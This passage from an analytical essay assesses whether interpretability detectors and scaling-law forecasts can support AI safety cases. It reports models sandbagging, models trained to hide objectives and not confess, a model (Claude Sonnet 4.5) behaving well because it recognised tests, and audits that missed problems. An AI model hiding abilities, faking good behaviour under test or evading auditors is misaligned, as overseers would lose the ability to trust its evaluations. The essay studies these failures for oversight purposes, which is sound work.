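Reviewers can look at how AI researchers work instead of arguing about which field AI most resembles. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) lists conditions that make a finding less likely to be true, including small studies, small effects, flexible definitions, financial interests and many teams racing for a positive result. To see the effect of study size, suppose researchers test 1,100 ideas, of which 100 are true, and the usual statistical threshold lets through 5% of the false ones. If their studies are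 so small that they detect only 20% of real effects, they will report 20 true findings and 50 false ones, so 29% of their positive results are right. Studies large enough to detect 80% of real effects would raise that to 62%, though bias would lower both figures.

Detectors of hidden goals do badly on several of these conditions. Researchers disagree about what counts as deception, they can try many signals before choosing one, and some work for companies that want to release the model. In their favour, another team can rerun an experiment on an identical copy of the model, which no psychologist can do with a person. I would start nearer to social science's one-half than to medicine's one-fifth. The scaling forecast has higher pedigree scores, so it should get a better starting point. But it has no old physics behind it, so even the 18% for climate projections looks generous when the new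 model is larger than any the developer has measured.

Other people will choose other groups, but the choice won't always affect the decision. In the invented case, the risk is 0.14% at 13% doubt and 0.5% at 50% doubt. Both are well over the board's limit of 0.05%, so the board should refuse either way. If the limit were 0.2%, the decision would depend on which group was chosen.

New evidence can also shrink the disagreement. Suppose a sound theory would pass an independent test 90% of the time and an unsound one 15% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the theory is sound by six. A reviewer who started with 13% doubt would have 2.4% after one pass, which is below the 4% that the board can accept. A reviewer who started with 50% would have 14% after one pass and 2.7% after two. Despite their disagreement about history, the second reviewer therefore needs just one more test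 than the first, provided that the two tests don't share a flaw. Somebody who thinks detectors are like the depression genes, and starts with 90% doubt, would want three or four passes.

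## How well interpretability findings have held up

Failure rates in other young sciences, such as psychology and cancer biology, suggest starting with roughly 50% doubt about a detector of hidden goals. Interpretability now has its own record, which should count for more than theirs.

Some people in the field hope for a test good enough to help clear a model for release. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes a "brain scan" that would very probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems through interpretability by 2027, which is now less than a month away.

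### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes those numbers at every layer. Three common methods work on activations, and a safety case might cite any of them.

A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect a model's activations on two groups of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weight to each number in the activations. The probe adds up the weighted numbers and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The detector in the invented safety case works this way. Probes take very little compute to run, but they need correctly labelled examples, and they show only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it.

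Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each list of the model's activations by adding together a few patterns from a huge collection. Many of these patterns, called features, match something a person would recognise, such as hedging. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the collection covers about 3% of them at most, and a search through it that finds nothing about deception leaves the rest unchecked.

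Circuit analysis traces how parts of a model affect one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature helps activate "Texas", which helps activate "Austin". Researchers can test an account like this by changing one part and checking whether the answer changes as they predicted.

### Emotions in a dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The scientists wanted to show that an analysis that checks many places can find responses by chance. If it checks 1,000 places and each has a 5% chance of passing by accident, about 50 will pass.

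*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model. Researchers gave the network random weights and no training, then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They still found activity that tracked whether each review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Even a random network starts with the same numbers each time the word "awful" appears, so a probe can learn to detect the word.

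Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the simplest false findings, but it doesn't help when a result is much better than chance yet no better than the same method achieves on a random network. Sparse autoencoders have this problem too. Researchers often use an AI model to score how understandable their features are, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores don't separate trained models from random ones. So a long list of sensible-looking features is not by itself good evidence that anyone understands the model.

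The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network. Suppose the invented detector classifies 90% of test conversations correctly, and a detector built the same way on a random network gets 85%. Most of its success then comes from the words in the conversations rather than from what the trained model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar, but reports that it removed some false findings about probes and made others much smaller.

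One of the five parts of theory maturity is having documented failures, and interpretability now does fairly well on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures into four kinds: results that vary by chance, explanations that fit badly, rival explanations that fit equally well, and measurements of something other than what researchers claim to measure. A reviewer could use these as a list of defeaters.

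### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Rival explanations are the hardest of these failures to fix, because better data may not distinguish between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with six neurons between its inputs and its output, had learned the logical function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

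A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the field's usual standards would show which method the network used.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a small network trained to compute XOR, each of which reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations that matched their activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The study then started from two methods of computing XOR and looked for each inside the network. Together, the two methods fitted perfectly in 159 places. Most of the explanations contradict one another.

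The problem got worse in larger networks. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging because language models have to do many things. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but want anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why.

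For XOR, which has only four possible inputs, it doesn't matter which explanation is true if all the candidates make the same predictions. But a language model will be given inputs that nobody tested, and a safety case depends on what it does with them. Two explanations that agree on every test may disagree about those inputs.

### One prediction that failed and one that held up

Researchers expected a detector built from a few readable sparse autoencoder features to be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better in new situations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in 2025 by looking for harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) of kinds that the detectors had not seen in training. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect,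 and the autoencoder version did worse. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders, partly because of this result.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for an advantage where readable features ought to help, such as when data is scarce or mislabeled. Autoencoders at first looked promising for some other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but simple methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they found a strong enough method to compare against. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so this is not a fully independent replication. But both teams had wanted autoencoders to succeed, which makes their negative results more believable.

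The results are encouraging for probes, at least for detecting harmful requests. People can usually agree on whether a request is harmful, so researchers can label their examples with some confidence. They can't yet do this for deception or hidden goals. A board should therefore discount a claim that a probe detects deception or hidden goals more than a claim that one detects harmful requests, even if the developer uses the same kind of probe for both.

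A prediction about a circuit held up better. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a feature connected with refusing requests, which seemed to turn the model's attention away from the correct answer. If that was right, suppressing the feature should restore accuracy. When they suppressed it, accuracy rose to 93%.

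The successful intervention is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of existing data, because it could easily have failed. But it covers only one model and one narrow task, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A failure would have been hard to interpret, because models often have several routes to the same behaviour. Switching off one part may change nothing even if the model normally relies on it.

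### Looking for planted secrets

Anyone making a safety case needs to know how often these tools find a hidden problem. Researchers can measure this by planting one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. Amodei says some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, though an ordinary search by meaning, which doesn't involve looking inside the model, also worked well.

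Estimating a success rate takes more than one model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering users. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

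| Tools available to the auditor | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that makes the target continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that chooses how the target's answers begin | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a change to the target's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside helped with some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when researchers had planted the behaviour through written descriptions and trained the model fairly lightly against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, they made the auditor slightly worse than it was with chat alone.

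One problem is that internal tools produce false leads. The change meant to make models honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these. In other cases, the tool worked but the auditor didn't understand the result. A sparse autoencoder picked up features about programming competitions in a model that secretly cheated on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking the model general questions about puzzles. Today's best models would probably use the same tools better.

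Autoencoders had one clear success. On one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using an autoencoder. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that work from outside the model.

AuditBench has no innocent models, so it can't be used to measure how often an auditor would accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both false accusations and missed sandbaggers, which are models that hide an ability during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those two. After up to 160 hours of work, the second team had classified one model correctly, having missed a sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.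 Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators had trouble knowing when to trust them. The most useful result was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from a test restored its full ability every time. A developer who does this routinely can measure what a model can do without first deciding whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that learned to sandbag in other ways might be harder to restore.

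### Problems that nobody planted

Success with planted behaviours shows that a method can work, but not how often it finds problems that arise by accident. Researchers don't know whether those are easier or harder to find.

Accidental problems could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their training was narrow, and that narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can often read. An accidental goal might be spread more widely. The auditors also knew that there was something to find and that it could be described in a sentence. But accidental problems could be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their models came from people trying to fool the investigators, while a model that decides to sandbag for its own reasons might write those reasons down.

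A method can also work well on one kind of planted model and fail on another. In AuditBench, the best tool overall made the target model continue plain text. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden goal would resemble, so a developer shouldn't quote the success rate from only one group.

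There is at least one good example of interpretability revealing a problem that nobody had planted in the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in its activations linked to recognising tests. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, uses this as its main example of what the field can contribute.

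The 8% figure is uncertain too. Changing a model's activations might make it misbehave for unrelated reasons, and Google DeepMind describes ruling this out as a core difficulty of such work. The change also removed only part of the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher. But even an inexact figure was enough to show Anthropic that the 0% was unreliable.

Interpretability methods have also missed a problem that nobody had planted as a test. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5 did not adequately warn of the July incident. One success and one miss are far too few to calculate a rate, and people are more likely to hear about a hidden problem that somebody eventually found than about one that stayed hidden.

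### What the specialists now promise

Researchers at two rival companies have adopted more modest aims. Google DeepMind's team had hoped to understand fully how neural networks work. It says progress towards that goal, including its own, has been disappointing, and it now judges methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Nanda, who leads the team and favours interpretability as one layer among several, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

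In a companion article on the safety implications, Google DeepMind's team says it thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but "weak at being complete or precise". It therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into some code, investigators would try to find out whether it was scheming or confused, rather than try to prove that it never schemes.

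Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work. It now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of incidents. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to a greater need for this work, since newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their thinking and there have been more incidents to explain.

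If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers could be tempted to rely too much on interpretability, because tools that read activations would become more valuable without becoming more accurate. A board should expect future safety cases to depend more heavily on these tools, and should ask each time whether the tools themselves have improved.

Interpretability methods have improved in some ways. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar, so Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) trained an autoencoder on the average activity over a whole message. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the usual method mostly picked out features about arithmetic, while the new one picked out a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the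 new method's descriptions 77% of the time. But when each description had to be matched to one of ten messages, the new ones were matched correctly 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the usual method.

In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a new version of a tool for reading out the concepts a model is using partway through its work. It found the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. This is an early result from Anthropic's own programme, so independent replication is still a weak point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also did not measure how often the tool would miss a hidden goal.

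### "We found a problem" and "there is no problem"

An unreliable tool can still lead to a finding that anyone can check. Suppose an autoencoder's output suggests that a model is biased against AI regulation. An auditor can test this by asking the model about a dozen proposed laws and comparing its answers with those of other models. If the answers confirm the bias, the finding no longer depends on how often the autoencoder is wrong or whether the theory behind it is right.

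No such check is available when the tool finds nothing, so the conclusion depends on how often the tool misses problems. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit turns up nothing that holds up on checking. If the model is like AuditBench's easiest group and the auditors use the best tool, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If it is like the hardest group, where the tools' average success rate was 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Both figures rest on the generous assumption that a model without a hidden goal would always pass the audit.

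The audit would have to catch about 99% of hidden goals to bring the chance of an undetected one down to 0.1%. Demonstrating that catch rate would take about 300 independent test models without a miss. AuditBench has 56 models and 14 behaviours, and the tools tested on it missed a great deal.

An unconfirmed alarm is weak evidence too, as the salmon and the three innocent models show. It gives reviewers a reason to investigate, but they shouldn't report it as a discovery. Some alarms will be hard to confirm or rule out, because a model waiting for an opportunity to misbehave may do nothing wrong while anyone is checking.

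| Use in a safety case | Does the record support it now? |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | Yes, if the auditors also use tools that work from outside the model |
| Reporting a problem | Yes, once the model's behaviour confirms it |
| Checking whether a good test result is genuine | Yes, as with Sonnet 4.5, though the corrected figure may be rough |
| Monitoring for harmful requests | Yes, as one layer, if the developer measures misses on new kinds of attack |
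| Explaining an incident | Partly, if the explanation correctly predicts the result of a new intervention |
| Showing that a model has no hidden goals | No |

The hypothetical developer used its detector for the last of these. It could keep the detector and instead make a claim that the record supports, namely that it searched for hidden goals in several ways, confirmed certain problems and fixed them. The board would learn something useful about the model and about how carefully the developer had looked, but it would still need other grounds for believing that nothing was left to find.

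## How well scaling results have held up

The other theory in the invented safety case is the scaling law used to forecast that the new model can't guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast that a model trained with a given amount of computing power will lack a dangerous ability (a forecast by size), or that no model will have the ability before, say, the end of next year (a forecast by date). Both kinds are most useful before training starts, when there is no model to test.

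Scaling forecasts predict what a model can do in two steps. The first step predicts the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the computing power used to train it. The second predicts the model's abilities from its loss. Researchers have tested the first step much more thoroughly than the second.

### From computing power to loss

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

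The best-known formula for loss comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are penalties for too small a model and too little text. Researchers estimate the constants by training many small models. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

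In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described using this kind of formula to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately. The company made the forecast shortly after training began, based on models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

### The correction of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training text as C^0.27, where C is the computing budget. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built some very large models, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

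Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the exponents for model size and amount of training text should both be about 0.5. With ten times the computing power, the model and its training text should each be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using roughly as much computing power as Gopher had required. Chinchilla got 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

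A safety case written in 2021 could easily have failed by assuming that a model a quarter of Gopher's size must be less capable than Gopher. Under that assumption, Chinchilla would have been cleared without further review. A safety case that relied on forecasts by date would have done badly too. Professional forecasters had expected the best score on those exam questions to reach 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that score 15 months early.

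Hoffmann's correction also contained errors. For *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recovered Hoffmann's data from a published graph but could not reproduce the constants in the formula. Hoffmann's margins of error were also too narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The refitted formula still supported Hoffmann's main advice of about 20 tokens per parameter, which his team had also reached by two other methods.

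| | Hoffmann's printed value | Besiroglu's value |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The new constants barely affect the advice, but they can reverse other conclusions. The printed constants imply that no model of any size trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla's loss, while Besiroglu's imply that a model about eight times Gopher's size could. A regulator who argued that a shortage of text would keep models below some level of performance could have been relying on fitting and rounding errors.

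Researchers did not explain why Kaplan's exponents were wrong until 2024. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way Kaplan's team adjusted the learning rate, the size of each training step. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, instead traced the error to two other choices. Kaplan's team had left the parameters that turn tokens into numbers out of its count, though these make up a much larger share of small models than of big ones, and it had studied only models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes to Hoffmann's formula, they got roughly Kaplan's exponent. A separate study by Tomer Porian and colleagues also found that the learning-rate schedule was not the cause, though it gave more weight to other details of how Kaplan's team trained small models.

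Kaplan's curve fitted his team's models, so a closer look at the fit would not have revealed the problem. Extrapolation is still the weak point. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas by fitting them to models with one ratio of training text to model size and then predicting the loss at other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%. In *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a more accurate formula, the errors of Hoffmann's formula were three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

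### From loss to ability

Loss matters to a board because it may predict how well a model performs useful tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used another team's published results to test how well loss predicts scores on 46 standard tasks. On 18 (39%), performance improved along a smooth curve that researchers could extrapolate. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

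The trend also depended on how researchers ran the experiment. On one test of common sense, accuracy rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, although both teams trained models on some of the same text. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better.

The missing 61% is not the chance that a safety forecast will fail dangerously. If a task has a noisy trend, a careful developer can notice this and decline to forecast. If performance falls with scale, a forecast based on smaller models will probably overestimate what the larger model can do, which is the safer mistake. An abrupt rise is the dangerous pattern, because everything looks fine until it happens. Lourie and colleagues relied on fairly small models and existing data, and they expect that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

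### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues made abrupt rises in ability famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, models were close to useless at some arithmetic problems until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly.

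Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as right only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets 11% of answers right, and at 95%, 60%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden jump when only complete answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

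Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which some breakthroughs also remained after the measure was changed. So scoring with partial credit gives earlier warning of some abilities but not all.

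For dangerous abilities, the all-or-nothing score may be the score that matters. A novice following a ten-step recipe for a pathogen gets nothing if one step is wrong, so the danger could rise abruptly even if the model improves smoothly at each step. Schaeffer's argument is still useful to developers because it suggests measuring the steps. A developer who tests only whether novices finish the whole recipe could see the success rate jump from 0.1% with one model to 11% with the next.

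### One hour to 27 hours

The most closely watched forecast of AI capabilities by date is based on METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model of March 2025. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, perhaps faster in 2024.

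Rounding the start to one hour, the seven-month trend gives this forecast for November 2026, 20 months later:

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The forecast was too low by a factor of almost four.

The two figures come from different tests, though. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on work that required judgement. The change of tasks could therefore have widened or narrowed the gap between 7 and 27 hours.

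Results on the old tasks had already cast doubt on the seven-month trend. On that trend, models would reach eight hours in December 2026, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, ten months earlier. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still hard enough. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this looked much too low, and Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. METR's 27 hours is closer to the January forecast, but because the tasks changed, nobody can say which forecast was better.

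The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of up to that size, the true figure behind METR's 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which would leave it unclear whether a model was within a safety case's limit of, say, 40 hours.

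Equal multiples in time horizon don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who extrapolated from the easier increase would overestimate the speed of later progress.

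Many trends also depend on developers continuing to improve models in the same way. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Epoch warns that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, so models are easy to train by trial and reward. The speed-up may not extend to other work.

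Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time-horizon charts make AI look far too capable. At an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the tasks similar models could do in OpenAI's own research, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Real research tasks are messier than tests, and some may be impossible for anyone. Naam's comparison also requires converting from another index of ability, so the ratios are rough. But they suggest that even when a forecast of test scores is too low, a forecast of real-world ability based on those scores can be too high.

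### OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed including loss in safety rules. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss (perplexity = e^L). Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete goal.

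OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

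A forecast of when models will reach that range depends on which years it extrapolates from. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

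This doesn't mean Hoffmann's formula failed. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against computing power, which would help show how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more basic concern from Toby Ord, co-author of the argument-failure formula, that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little test data.

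The larger problem is inferring ability from loss. The loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. A limit on loss would have missed most of that progress.

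Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes a similar objection. Kaplan, a co-author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, still considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of ability and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan worries that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

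Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap would only about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially if a cap pushed developers to concentrate on other methods.

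Scores from different companies aren't comparable yet either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is about as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. Each company also tests on its own private code, which is harder to adjust for, given what Lourie and colleagues found about changing the test text.

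Even on the same text, a model with lower loss can be less accurate, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 51%, that token is always its first choice, and its loss is 0.67. Suppose a second model gives the correct token 99% on four-fifths of the text but only 20% on the rest, where it prefers a wrong token. Its first choice is wrong a fifth of the time, but its loss is only 0.33 because it is so confident when it is right.

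It still makes sense for companies to publish loss, and a sudden fall would be a good reason to run more tests. But the link between loss and particular abilities is not yet well established. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched a loss of 0.76 to mathematical ability after the fact, and the forecast for 0.70 is too vague to be proved wrong. Pachocki could make that forecast testable by naming, before the next model reaches 0.70, some abilities it should have and some it should still lack.

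### Which forecasts deserve a large discount

Readers should discount a forecast of loss only slightly if the developer trains the new model in the same way as the smaller ones, keeps a similar ratio of training text to model size, and extrapolates only a short distance. The forecast of GPT-4's loss is a good precedent. The discount should be larger if any of these conditions changes, for example because the developer has just found a better training method.

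When a developer forecasts that a model will lack a particular ability, the 61% of tasks without a predictable trend is a more relevant starting point than the 18% failure rate for climate projections. The developer can reduce doubt about the forecast by showing a smooth trend on that ability in its own models, scoring the separate steps, and correctly predicting the performance of a model it left out of the fit. A general index of ability is a poor substitute, because a model can improve at biology faster than the index rises.

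Forecasts that give a date should get the least weight, since they depend on what every developer will invent as well as on how models scale. They should also expire quickly. If models are at one-eighth of a dangerous time horizon, they will reach it in 21 months at the old doubling time but in 11 at the new one.

The hypothetical developer has already trained its model, so it can test most of what the model can do instead of forecasting it. It still has to forecast what users will get out of the model over the next year, with better tools and more computing power for each question. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI asking how much computing power safety tests should allow if ability depends on it. The developer could test at several computing budgets, including some far above what users can afford now. If the model still fails at the highest budget, the developer has to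 extrapolate much less.

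## Whether the discount applies to warnings too, and what decision follows

People who warn that AI is dangerous also rely on young theories, for example about which goals a model picks up in training or how fast AI systems will improve their successors. If a regulator discounts the detector because nobody has tested it properly, the developer can fairly ask why the regulator doesn't also discount a forecast of catastrophe.

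### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

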